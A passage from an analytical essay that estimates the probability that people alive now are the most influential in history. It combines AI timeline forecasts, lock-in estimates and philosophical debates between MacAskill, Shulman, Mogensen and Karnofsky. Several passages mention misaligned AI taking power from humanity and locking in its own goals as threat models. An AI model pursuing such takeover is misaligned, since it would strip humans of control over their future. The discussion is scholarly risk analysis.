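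Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the evidence that people underestimate AI is about its capabilities, while T requires a change in the world. Eighteen months is also a short test for forecasts that extend to 2050.

### From a median date to a probability

The value of p depends on both the median date and how widely the forecaster spreads the probability around it. Erdil's two figures illustrate this if we treat both as forecasts of T, although they concern slightly different milestones. Counting from the end of 2026, the figures imply a 20% chance that the wait is less than 2 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 14.

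Suppose that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which allows for a long tail of late dates. The 20% point of a bell curve is 0.842 standard deviations below the middle, so the standard deviation is

ln(14/2) / 0.842 = 2.31

The end of 2050 is 24 years away, which is ln(24/14)/2.31, or 0.23, standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. p is the share of the curve below this point, 59%. The end of the century is 74 years away, or 0.72 standard deviations above the middle, which gives a 76% probability of T-like AI by 2100. The difference of 17 percentage points is the chance that it first arrives between 2051 and 2100, so we have to reduce a probability for the whole century before using it as p.

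The next table repeats the calculation with a later median and a narrower spread.

| Median | Standard deviation | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1 | 71% | 95% |
| 2040 | 2.31 | 59% | 76% |
| 2060 | 1 | 36% | 78% |
| 2060 | 2.31 | 44% | 63% |

Greater uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive lowers p, the probability that it arrives by 2050, if the median forecast is before 2050, and raises p if the median is later. So someone who is very unsure about the timing can't justify a tiny p by pointing to a late median.

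Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project's date for the superhuman researcher assumes no deliberate slowdown. The p in the hinge calculation is unconditional. A five-year pause would hardly change p, but a lasting ban or a catastrophic war could.

### Three values of p

For the values below, T occurs when the capability arrives. Someone who agrees with Karger's economists that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly can lower either p or l, the probability that T leads to lock-in, but lowering both would count the same doubt twice.

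- The low value is 11%, from Davidson's prior as Epoch AI extends it to 2050. It takes no account of what AI systems can already do, so it is hard to defend as a forecast in 2026.
- The middle value is 60%, rounded from the calculation with Erdil's figures as Patel reports them. It is a little above the figure of just over 50% implied by the 2023 survey.
- The high value is 95%, based on the range that Lifland and colleagues give for AI that beats top experts before 2028. They don't give a figure for 2050. But if we start from their 35% to 65% and add a 10% chance in each later year that it hasn't yet happened, the result is 94% to 97%.

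## The chance that advanced AI fixes the long-run future

A timeline forecast gives only the probability that transformative AI arrives. The hinge claim also depends on l, the chance that such AI leads to extinction or a lasting lock-in, and on u, the chance that people alive now are the most influential if it does. Several writers have published figures that imply a value for l. There are many arguments about u but hardly any numerical estimates.

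### Catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe destroys most of the future's potential value, and can happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and makes the future almost worthless, but conserves a few humans as we conserve giant pandas. Lock-in is a broader idea, because good outcomes can be permanent too. If a world government used AI to guarantee everyone's rights for a billion years, that would be lock-in but not a catastrophe. Estimates of existential risk from AI therefore leave out part of l.

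*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) gives a more exact definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but notes that it has no sharp boundary because it doesn't specify how much of the uncertainty has to disappear. The world can also keep changing after a lock-in. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the first superintelligence. The winner's form of government might change many times, but the future could still be permanently different because of which country won.

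### How AI could make values last

People who doubt that lock-in is possible often say that the effects of our choices will eventually fade, as those of most past choices seem to have done. MacAskill replies that the causes of historical change may end. So far, rulers have always died, and they have never been able to determine the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

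AGI could remove all of these limits. MacAskill summarises the method from *AGI and Lock-in* by imagining a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or it builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the meaning is in dispute.
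3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that newer systems haven't drifted away from their goals.

The last step would be like asking Madison and Hamilton today what the US Constitution means. The method doesn't strictly require a single world power. A country could use it at home and later dominate the world, or keep a stable share of global power. Two rivals could also sign a treaty that AI systems enforce, if each can inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them.

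MacAskill describes other routes. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator might then not need surveillance, because citizens could be designed never to want to rebel. Even without a dictator, a society that designs its children to share its morality could lose the disagreement between generations that moral progress may depend on. People could also edit their own minds, and a religious zealot might make their faith immune to evidence.

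These examples show that lock-in is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. The constitution method works only if somebody can reliably give an AGI the intended goal, wants to settle things permanently, and can prevent rivals from interfering. If the first condition fails, l may not fall by much, because the AI could take over and lock in its own goals. The other two conditions matter more. Leaders may prefer to stay free to change their minds, and if there are many competing powers, they may never agree on anything permanent.

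### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. As MacAskill notes, almost two-thirds of this came from misaligned superintelligence, so the AI part was about 1 in 10. Dividing that by the chance that such AI arrives this century gives the risk of catastrophe given arrival. This risk is 1 in 5 if the chance of arrival is 1 in 2, for example, but only 1 in 9 if the chance is 9 in 10. Someone who has raised their estimate of that chance since 2020 therefore can't keep both the 1 in 10 and the 1 in 5. The remaining 1 in 15 of Ord's total comes from other dangers and isn't part of p × l × u.

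Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century, and set out the steps behind it:

- There is about a 2/3 chance that by 2100 AI can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.
- If so, there is at least a 1/2 chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events, perhaps because digital people or misaligned AI have replaced them.
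- If that happens too, there is at least a 1/2 chance that the new main force can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives 1/3, and including the third gives 1/6. These values roughly match Karnofsky's range, which covers two senses of "most important", only the stricter of which requires a stable civilisation. The first step is a timeline forecast, so l depends only on the other two steps, which put it at 1/4 or more. Unlike Ord's figure, this estimate includes good outcomes.

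Karnofsky also answered the objection that any particular century is very unlikely to be the most important. If the future lasts billions of years, a uniform prior gives this century a chance below 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 10% chance that people launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has an average chance of 1 in 1,000 of being the one that matters most for the launch. Karnofsky accepted that this was still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion. Raising it to between 15% and 30% takes a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, and his evidence for an update that large was rapid growth and the short history of AI research.

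The third step is the weakest part of the estimate. In a follow-up, *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Karnofsky called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" because it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the argument at length, but their work supports the claim that AGI could make lock-in possible more strongly than it supports a probability of one half.

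### Whether MacAskill has changed his mind

In 2019, MacAskill's posterior probability for the hinge claim, which is about when resources do the most good, was 0.1% to 1%. In a January 2020 interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said he had lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction over the next hundred years and that AI stood out a bit less to him as a pivotal technology. He also distinguished the hinge claim from the claim that most of the future is being settled at about the present time.

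By 2022 MacAskill was giving lock-in much more emphasis. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson took the book to claim that no period in history matters more than roughly the next hundred years. But the passage Hanson quotes claims only that "we can be pivotal" if we choose wisely.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects the "expected variance in the value of the future" to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future are spread, so he expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be. He attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Forethought's *Better Futures* helps to explain why. It distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of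 value this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future will be if we survive. MacAskill thinks there is more room to improve flourishing.

MacAskill doesn't appear to have published a new posterior for the hinge claim, and the figure of a third can't replace the old one because it doesn't measure what an altruist can achieve. Still, it is in tension with his earlier scepticism. The expected shares of all centuries can't add up to more than the whole, so if this century's share is a third, at most one later century can have a larger one. Quite possibly none does, since nobody knows which century that would be. In 2019 MacAskill thought it would be extraordinary if almost everything were decided around now. A third is less than almost everything, but it is still an enormous share for one century out of millions.

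The one-third fall in expected variance gives a rough value of l. Suppose this century either settles the long-run future completely or leaves it entirely open. The expected variance then falls by a fraction equal to the probability of complete lock-in, so that probability is 1/3. If lock-in can come only through transformative AI, and such AI has a 2/3 chance of arriving this century, l is 1/2. If it is almost certain to arrive, l is about 1/3.

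The table collects these conversions. They are illustrations, and they assume that l is the same whether AI arrives before or after 2050.

| Source | Published figure | Assumed chance of such AI this century | Implied l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 1 in 10 for catastrophe from AI | 1/2 | 20%, bad outcomes only |
| Karnofsky | At least 1/2 × 1/2, given AI | Not needed | At least 25% |
| Forethought | A third of the variance | 2/3 | 50% |

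The three figures aren't independent. Ord, Karnofsky and MacAskill have discussed these questions with one another for years, and all three estimates are judgements that aren't based on a record of past cases.

### The case for a low l

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. They contrast this with technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will simply remove such bottlenecks, which they attribute to the many AI chief executives who predict a century of progress within a few years. They argue that existing institutions will be an important source of stability but also need serious reform. They want several kinds of defence against AI's risks, centred on societal resilience,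 with alignment as only one part.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that we shouldn't think of AI as a separate species. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both changed how people live without giving anyone permanent control of the future.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument gives two reasons to lower l, though they don't estimate it themselves. Anyone who wants to lock in their values has to get control of armies, courts and companies, which may adopt AI slowly. A slow transition also gives opponents time to notice what is happening and catch up.

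The argument is mainly about pace, however, and a slow transition could still end in lock-in. If AI systems gradually take over the work of soldiers, judges and officials, then after fifty years the institutions that once slowed change could prevent it. MacAskill, by contrast, thinks it at least reasonably likely that AGI will arrive in our lifetimes and drive explosive technological progress, taking society through immortality, designed minds and the settlement of space within years or decades. That would squeeze many later turning points into this century, whereas if Kapoor and colleagues are right, they will stay spread out and AI will settle less. Much of the disagreement about l is therefore about how fast the world changes *after* AI becomes capable.

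Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates two very different ways in which values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and suppress every deviation, or the universe could become stable and competition among many evolving groups could select the values that spread best. The second would be a lock-in that nobody chose and perhaps nobody could have prevented. That possibility would raise l and lower u.

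Someone convinced by the case for slow change could reasonably use 5% as an illustrative value of l. Karnofsky's minimum of 25% can serve as a middle value, and the 50% from MacAskill's variance estimate as a high one.

### Why a high risk isn't enough

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of ending history whatever anyone does. A donor with a billion dollars then has no influence over the outcome. If the chance is 2% but a billion dollars would halve it, the donor can reduce the risk by one percentage point.

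The value at stake may also be smaller than it seems. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation too, so we can say the takeover would be bad for the long-run future only if we think that civilisation would be worse than one under human control.

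### Shulman's case for early influence

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman and MacAskill largely agreed about what determines influence but disagreed about which factors matter most. Influence rises with the number of pivotal events that people can affect and with their knowledge of how to affect them. It falls as the population grows, as more people spend money on the long-run future, and as it becomes more likely that an earlier event has already fixed that future.

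Shulman thought that population and pre-emption both strongly favour early times, as long as there is some chance of lock-in and somebody is trying to affect it. For example, even if settling other galaxies is about as likely to bring lock-in as settling the solar system, it might involve billions of times as many people, so one person's resources would be a far smaller share of the total. MacAskill objected that a small population doesn't help people who have no idea what to do. Perhaps nobody will do better than chance at improving the long-run future until there are computers the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential time would have a vast population. Shulman answered that he was talking about expected influence, and that a time with low expected influence could still turn out to be the most influential.

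Another commenter pointed out that a small present population is an advantage only if it is small compared with the future population. If every generation were a tenth as large, each person would control a larger share of the world's resources but could affect fewer people in the future. Today's population is comparatively small if people eventually settle space.

Shulman's remaining factor is that few people are trying. The first efforts in a field usually achieve the most. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than the global health projects donors can fund today, and founding the field of AI safety did more per person than expanding it by 1% does now. If everyone had the right values and knew how to act on them, one more altruist would add almost nothing.

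### MacAskill's inductive argument

MacAskill's main argument on the other side is that influence has risen over time and will probably continue to rise. He imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person believes that witches can summon storms, that werewolves live in Belgium, and that piles of straw produce mice. They don't know about most of the dangers to humanity, and couldn't prevent an asteroid impact even if they knew about the risk. They also think that slavery is natural and that heretics deserve torture. MacAskill concludes that this person should pass their money on to us.

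MacAskill thinks the same is true, less clearly, of people in 1920 or 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious subject after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. We still don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If people in later centuries learn these things, they should be able to do more good than we can with the same resources. MacAskill doesn't think this is a reason to wait forever, since learning will slow down and every delay leaves less of the future to improve.

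The argument about moral progress depends on what moral progress is. If moral values are only attitudes, a Victorian has little reason to leave money to descendants who reject Victorian values. MacAskill is more sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths that later people can discover.

In 2019 MacAskill wrote that nobody was aware of the risks from AI even in 1990. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed the possibility of AGI and global disaster from the beginning of the field, and that some people in the early twentieth century had already worried that engineered plagues could cause an apocalypse. He thought that altruists looking for such risks would have found both, and could have pushed for better arms control and started work on alignment theory decades earlier. MacAskill accepted that his claim was "at least too strong, and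 probably just wrong". He still wasn't sure that he would have picked out AI in the 1950s, and gave the example of a group of idealistic futurists in the late 1980s who concentrated on nanotechnology. In his later chapter, he accepts that people could have known about some of these risks by 1970, but says they could have done little about AI.

### Mogensen's criticism

Mogensen finds it odd that MacAskill relies on the argument that influence has risen steadily over time. This argument implies that we are more influential than everyone who came before us, and the self-sampling assumption gives that claim a low prior too. Most of MacAskill's evidence also compares the past with the present, so it does little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, as a steady rise would require.

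It is also surprising that influence could rise over time, because people in 1600 could affect everything we can, and us as well. MacAskill avoids this problem by leaving investment out of the definition of influence, so that much of what past people could achieve through their descendants doesn't count. The argument therefore depends heavily on the unclear line between spending and investing. The point about moral ignorance has a similar weakness, because believing in slavery doesn't reduce the good that a person *could* do, only the chance that they would choose to do it. Mogensen's revised definition deals with this by assuming that past people were trying to do the most good.

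Mogensen's more serious complaint is that MacAskill measures the change in how much good spending does, when he should measure the change relative to investing. Suppose a unit of spending and a unit of investment each did 1 unit of good in 1600 and each do 10 today. Spending has become ten times as effective, but the two options are equally good at both dates, so the increase alone is no reason to save.

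Even if the trend is real, it affects u less than the hinge claim as a whole, because u is conditional on AI arriving by 2050 and leading to lock-in. People born after a complete lock-in can't change the outcome, however much they know. Rising knowledge would therefore tend to give the most influence to the last people who can still change it. If lock-in follows AI within a few years, most of those people are alive now, although they may have more influence in the 2040s than they do today. If lock-in takes another century, they will mostly be people who haven't been born yet, or AI systems.

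### Rivals in the past and the future

Some earlier people may have been better placed than we are to influence the long-run future. Shulman favours 1960. Other candidates in MacAskill's 2019 post are the period when the major world religions began, the drafting of the US Constitution, the Second World War and the Cold War. MacAskill doubts that people at most of these times could have known what was at stake, but he thinks some of the American founders may have. John Adams wrote that the new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years" and so had to begin right.

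MacAskill's candidates for the most influential time include future events such as the founding of a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems. Governments might auction those systems to buyers who care little about returns in the distant future, which would let longtermists buy a lot of influence cheaply. For example, the Louisiana territory cost the United States $15 million (about $250 million today) and now makes up almost a quarter of the country. A complete lock-in would settle the terms of such an auction in advance, but they might stay open if only part of the future is locked in, such as the third of the variance that MacAskill now expects.

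As an illustration, the table calculates u by multiplying three probabilities: that someone can steer the lock-in in a predictable direction; that, if so, nobody later will be better placed to steer it than people alive now; and that, if both are true, nobody earlier was better placed. It assumes that u is zero if nobody can steer the lock-in.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
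| Someone can steer the lock-in | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Nobody later is better placed | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Nobody earlier was better placed | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| u, compared with later people only | 18% | 48% | 81% |
| u, compared with all of history | 9% | 29% | 65% |

The first row causes the most variation because it differs by a factor of three between the sceptical and confident columns. The arguments about population, crowding and knowledge are also least relevant to that row. Whether anyone can steer the lock-in depends on whether alignment research works, whether governments can restrain one another, and whether a donor or researcher can tell in advance which efforts will help.

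## How the posterior moves with each assumption

With estimates of p, l and u, we can work out a probability for the hinge claim, H. In these sums, H means that people alive now are the most influential of everyone who is alive now or will live later. It could be true because transformative AI arrives by 2050 and leads to lock-in, but it could also be true if no such AI arrives by then. Let b be its probability in that case, which covers dangers such as engineered pandemics as well as AI that arrives after 2050. Then

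P(H) = p × l × u + (1 − p) × b

Suppose p is 50%, l is 10%, u is 50% and b is 0.1%, which is the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range for the hinge claim. Out of 10,000 possible futures, AI arrives by 2050 in 5,000. It leads to lock-in in 500 of those, and people alive now are the most influential in 250 of the 500. H is also true in five of the 5,000 futures without AI by 2050. In total, H is true in 255 of the 10,000 futures, or 2.55%.

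The next table, also illustrative, repeats the sum for other values of p and l.

| | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1% | 0.14% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| l = 10% | 0.59% | 2.55% | 4.51% |
| l = 50% | 2.59% | 12.55% | 22.51% |

If l is 1%, P(H) stays below half a percent even if someone goes from doubting that AI will arrive to being 90% sure of it. Raising l from 1% to 50% has a much larger effect, even at the lowest value of p.

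The formula assigns H zero probability if AI arrives without causing lock-in. This simplification is reasonable. MacAskill expects people in the future to be far better informed than we are, partly because computers and AI will help them think, so AI without lock-in would tend to give them more influence than we have. Allowing H a 1% chance in that case would raise the result from 2.55% to 3%.

The result also depends on whether H requires a vast future, as MacAskill's version does. Under that version, if half of the lock-ins in which we are the most influential end in extinction with nobody to follow us, the contribution from AI falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. It stays at 2.5% under Mogensen's version, which doesn't have this requirement.

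### When a higher p lowers the probability

A value of 0.1% for b may be too low for anyone who takes lock-in through AI seriously, because AI that hasn't arrived by 2050 could still arrive soon afterwards. The curve based on Erdil's forecasts gave a 59% chance of arrival by 2050 and 76% by 2100. If AI hasn't arrived by 2050, it therefore has a 17/41, or 41%, chance of arriving by 2100. If such AI had a 50% chance of leading to lock-in, and people alive now then had a 25% chance of being the most influential, b would be about 5%.

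With b at 5% and u still at 50%, the rows of the table behave quite differently:

- If l is 50%, P(H) rises from 7% to 23% as p goes from 10% to 90%.
- If l is 10%, P(H) is 5% for every value of p.
- If l is 1%, P(H) *falls* from 4.55% to 0.95%.

We can see why by rearranging the formula:

P(H) = b + p × (l × u − b)

A higher p raises P(H) only if l × u is greater than b, which means we are more likely to be at the hinge with AI than without it. When l is 10%, l × u equals b, so learning that AI will arrive does not change P(H).

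A shorter AI timeline can also lower P(H), which is unusual but coherent. Someone might think that engineered pandemics make the present the most influential time, and also that AI would soon give later people much better ways to shape the future. But they couldn't get their 5% from late AI while also putting l at 1%, unless they had a reason to think AI is much more likely to cause lock-in if it arrives late.

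### The arrival of AI as evidence

We could instead start with a prior for the hinge claim and treat the arrival of AI as evidence. Imagine that it is 2050 and transformative AI has arrived. The Bayes factor is

P(T | H) / P(T | not-H)

Suppose P(T | H) is 95%, because if people alive now are at the hinge, AI is probably the reason. The other 5% allows for hinges that don't involve AI by 2050. The table shows the posterior for three priors and three values of P(T | not-H). MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 is for the most influential century, while Ord's priors of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 are for a century with a decisive event, so the rows concern somewhat different claims.

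| Prior | P(T given not-H) = 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0019% | 0.019% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.095% | 0.94% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 9.1% | 50% | 83% |

With a prior of 1 in 20 and a P(T | not-H) of 5%, the Bayes factor is 95/5, or 19. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are even, a probability of 50%.

The columns on the right describe people who would be astonished by the arrival of AI. Anyone's forecast p has to equal the average of their two conditional probabilities:

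p = P(T | H) × P(H) + P(T | not-H) × P(not-H)

In the case with the 83% posterior, p is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or only 5.7%. When the prior for H is tiny, the first term hardly matters and P(T | not-H) is almost the same as p. So someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and puts p at 60% can't get a Bayes factor above about 1.7, because they already expect AI to arrive and learn little when it does.

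### Why the two methods disagree

With p at 50%, l at 10% and u at 50%, the formula puts P(H | T), the probability of H if AI arrives, at 5%. Starting from a prior of 1 in 100,000, Bayes' rule puts it at 0.0019%, about 2,600 times lower. The formula calculates this probability as l × u, so the estimate depends on arguments about what AI will do and who can influence it. Bayes' rule derives it from the prior, and arguments about lock-in affect the result only if they change the inputs.

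The methods agree if we give them the same beliefs. If we start with the formula's 2.55% as the prior instead of 1 in 100,000, P(T | H) is 2.5/2.55, or 98%, and P(T | not-H) is 47.5/97.45, or 49%. The Bayes factor is then about 2, and the posterior is 5%, as before. The results therefore differ because the priors differ. Someone who keeps the prior of 1 in 100,000, a p of 50% and a u of 50% would have to set l to at most 1 in 25,000.

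That looks absurd because the two starting figures rely on different knowledge. The 1 in 100,000 is for a century picked at random from a long history, while the 50% forecast is for a century with computers, large AI companies and an industry that spends heavily on research. If we knew nothing about our century, we would also have to say that transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive in it, because AI can first arrive in only one century.

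Suppose history lasts 100,000 centuries, transformative AI first arrives in one of them, and there is a 10% chance that the century in which it arrives is also the most influential. Someone with no information about which century they live in has a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in the most influential one and the same chance of living in the one in which AI arrives. If they learn that AI arrives in theirs, the chance that it is the most influential rises to 10%. The Bayes factor is about 11,000, because AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the most influential century and only about a 9 in a million chance of arriving in any particular other century.

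The argument from AI resembles the argument from rapid growth, but AI would arrive in a single century, while rapid growth might last for 100 centuries. If the argument that AI will be decisive is sound, it therefore favours our century over those just before and after it.

The low prior is therefore compatible with a fairly high P(H | T), provided that the knowledge behind our forecast of AI also counts as evidence about the hinge. But the example assumes the 10%, and choosing that figure is the same problem as estimating l × u. The figure may be about right if transformative AI is one of ten equally plausible turning points, but it is far too high if AI is one of a thousand.

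### How much news about AI can change the answer

Once all our probabilities rest on the same knowledge, there is a strict limit on how much the arrival of AI can raise P(H). The probability that H is true *and* AI arrives can't be greater than the probability that H is true. In symbols, p × P(H | T) ≤ P(H), so

P(H | T) ≤ P(H) / p

If p is 50%, learning for certain that AI will arrive can at most double P(H). If p is 95%, learning this can raise P(H) by at most about 5%, for example from 10% to 10.5%.

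News that AI will *not* arrive can have a much larger proportional effect. Someone with the 2.55% from the worked example would go up to 5% if AI arrived by 2050 and down to 0.1% if it didn't. These must average to 2.55%, because nobody can expect in advance that the evidence will move them in a particular direction.

The limit applies only to learning that AI arrives, and news about AI often carries other information. For example, the evidence in 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research shortens timelines, but it also supports one step of the story in which AI improves itself until it can settle the future. Suppose that such news raises p from 50% to 95% and l from 10% to 20%, while u stays at 50%. P(H) then rises from 2.55% to 9.5%, nearly a fourfold increase. The change in p alone would have raised it to just under 4.8%.

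If someone's probability for the hinge claim has risen tenfold since 2021, and they didn't put p below 10% before, expecting AI sooner can't explain the whole rise. They must also have changed their mind about lock-in, influence, or the prior.

### MacAskill's argument in reverse

The same inequality lets us reason from doubts about the hinge claim to doubts about AI. MacAskill does this in reply to people who claim only that the present is enormously influential, not that it is the *most* influential time. In the story he takes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the development of superhuman AI determines everything that follows. If that story implies the hinge claim, and the hinge claim is hard to believe, then the story is hard to believe too.

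Suppose someone has considered all the evidence and gives H a probability of 1%. The table shows the highest values they can then give to P(H | T), to l if u is 50%, and to u if l is 25%. These limits are illustrative and leave out the possibility of hinges without AI. Including it would only lower them.

| p | Highest P(H given T) | Highest l if u = 50% | Highest u if l = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
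| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |

A low p can account for most of the doubt. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence only "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, so a sceptic could accept the rest of the argument and dispute the date. If p is 90%, the sceptic has to believe instead that AI will arrive but almost certainly won't both settle the future and give people living today the most influence over how it does so.

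This needn't mean rejecting the story. In a footnote, MacAskill points out that people who live before a lock-in can also be very influential, for instance by preventing an earlier extinction or by shaping the values of those alive when the lock-in happens. AI might settle everything in 2040 even though somebody during the Cold War was better placed to influence the result. That wouldn't make the version of H used here false, because it leaves out the past. It would be false only if the people best placed to influence the lock-in were born later, or if nobody could steer it at all.

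### The case for keeping the low probability

A limit of 2% on l × u allows fairly moderate values of each, such as l at 10% and u at 20%, whose product is exactly 2%. The sceptical values from the previous section, with l at 5% and u at 18%, give 0.9%, which is below the limit even when p is 90%. Someone who thinks institutions change slowly and outcomes are hard to steer could choose those values without using the self-sampling assumption.

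l could be low because AI may be only one of several revolutions still to come. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and still be followed by several changes of the same size before anyone builds a stable galactic civilisation. They thought the number of such changes could alter the probability by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred. If ten remain, including AI, and each is equally likely to settle the future, l is 10%.

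The reply was that later revolutions may well come, but AI could speed up history enough to bring many of them into this century, in which case it would hardly matter which one was decisive. This is a good answer if H is a claim about this century, but a weaker one if H is about people alive now, because the decisive change might come in the 2090s, when most of today's adults will be dead.

MacAskill also has a reason to distrust the arguments for a high l. The Bostrom–Yudkowsky story has several steps, and each could fail even after AI had transformed the economy. If a low prior makes the conclusion probably false, the error is more likely to be in one of these steps than in the AI forecast, which years of measured progress now support.

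Weakening the hinge claim slightly doesn't avoid the problem of a low prior. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* considers the claim that this is one of the ten most influential times. That claim's prior is ten times higher, so if the original prior is 1 in 100,000, the weaker claim's is 1 in 10,000. MacAskill allows that the weaker claim may be more than ten times less suspicious, but he still finds it extremely unlikely without very powerful evidence.

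### The case for giving up the low prior

The table also shows that if someone keeps P(H) at 1% while p rises from 10% to 90%, the highest l they can accept (with u at 50%) falls from 20% to 2.2%. This is awkward because faster progress in AI would make them more confident that AI won't settle the future, even if they had learned nothing about its effects. Someone reasoning this way should probably let P(H) rise instead.

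Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability (p) that advanced AI arrives (T) and a 1% probability that we live at the most influential time (H), with all of that 1% coming from cases where AI arrives. P(H | T) is then 10%. If they learn only that AI is more likely to arrive than they thought, P(H | T) should stay the same, so by Bayes' rule they should raise P(H) to 9% when p rises to 90%. If they kept P(H) at 1%, they would be using their prior as their posterior.

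More generally, Karnofsky is suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably mislead people who really do live in the most important century. He makes an exception for overwhelming evidence, but doesn't think we should assume that people will always have such evidence when they need it. For the same reason, he distrusts disbelieving everyone who says their cause is enormously important. Most people who say so are wrong, but someone who ignores them all will also ignore the ones who are right.

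In the 2020 debate about MacAskill's argument, one participant made an objection similar to Ord's, that the low prior proves too much. Before anyone had modelled how soot affects the climate, a philosopher could have argued that nuclear winter was almost impossible, because a serious risk of it would make the twentieth century too important. The same reasoning would give near-certain answers about whether people can control AI and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse.

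The same participant, who does a lot of forecasting, also questioned the arithmetic. Moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a posterior of about 0.1% requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000. Most of that has to come from informal considerations, such as how early we are in history and everyone living on one planet. If those can supply a factor of 100,000, it is hard to see why a good argument about AI couldn't supply another factor of 100. The participant added that people who believe the hinge claim usually take our early position for granted. MacAskill leaves it out of his prior, which makes their arguments about AI look hopelessly weak, and then adds it back as separate evidence.

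MacAskill confirmed that his central estimate was closer to 0.1% than to one in a million, but he hadn't meant to sound very confident in any figure. He also agreed with a more modest use of base rates, starting with an overall judgement about the hinge claim and then lowering it because such claims are usually false.

That modest use seems right, partly because the longer calculation is so uncertain. MacAskill's two example priors, 1 in 10^18 and 1 in 10^8, differ by a factor of 10^10, while his posterior range spans only a factor of ten. The participant supposed that the final odds, with a central estimate of 0.3%, could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, there is about a 25% chance that the odds are better than even, and the average probability is also about 25%, more than 80 times the central estimate. The width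 of the range is a guess, so this result doesn't justify adopting 25%, but someone that unsure of the calculation can't use it to defend 0.3% either.

Another participant asked how much of MacAskill's 0.1% came from the possibility that his own model was wrong. Suppose we put 80% confidence in a model that gives the hinge claim practically no chance, and 20% in other models that give it a 5% chance on average. The total is 1%, almost all of it from the other models. The exact size of the tiny prior would then barely affect the total, which depends mainly on how much confidence we should have in the other models and what they imply about AI.

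MacAskill seems to have changed his view. An interview with him by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has a section called "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". The interview's introduction says he was previously sceptical but now believes that humanity is entering one of the most critical periods it will ever face. This is weaker than the hinge claim, but the limit on updating suggests that AI timelines can't fully explain the change. If his p in 2019 had been a third, for example, certainty about AI would only have tripled his estimate, from 0.1–1% to 0.3–3%.

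### Early and present forecasts compared

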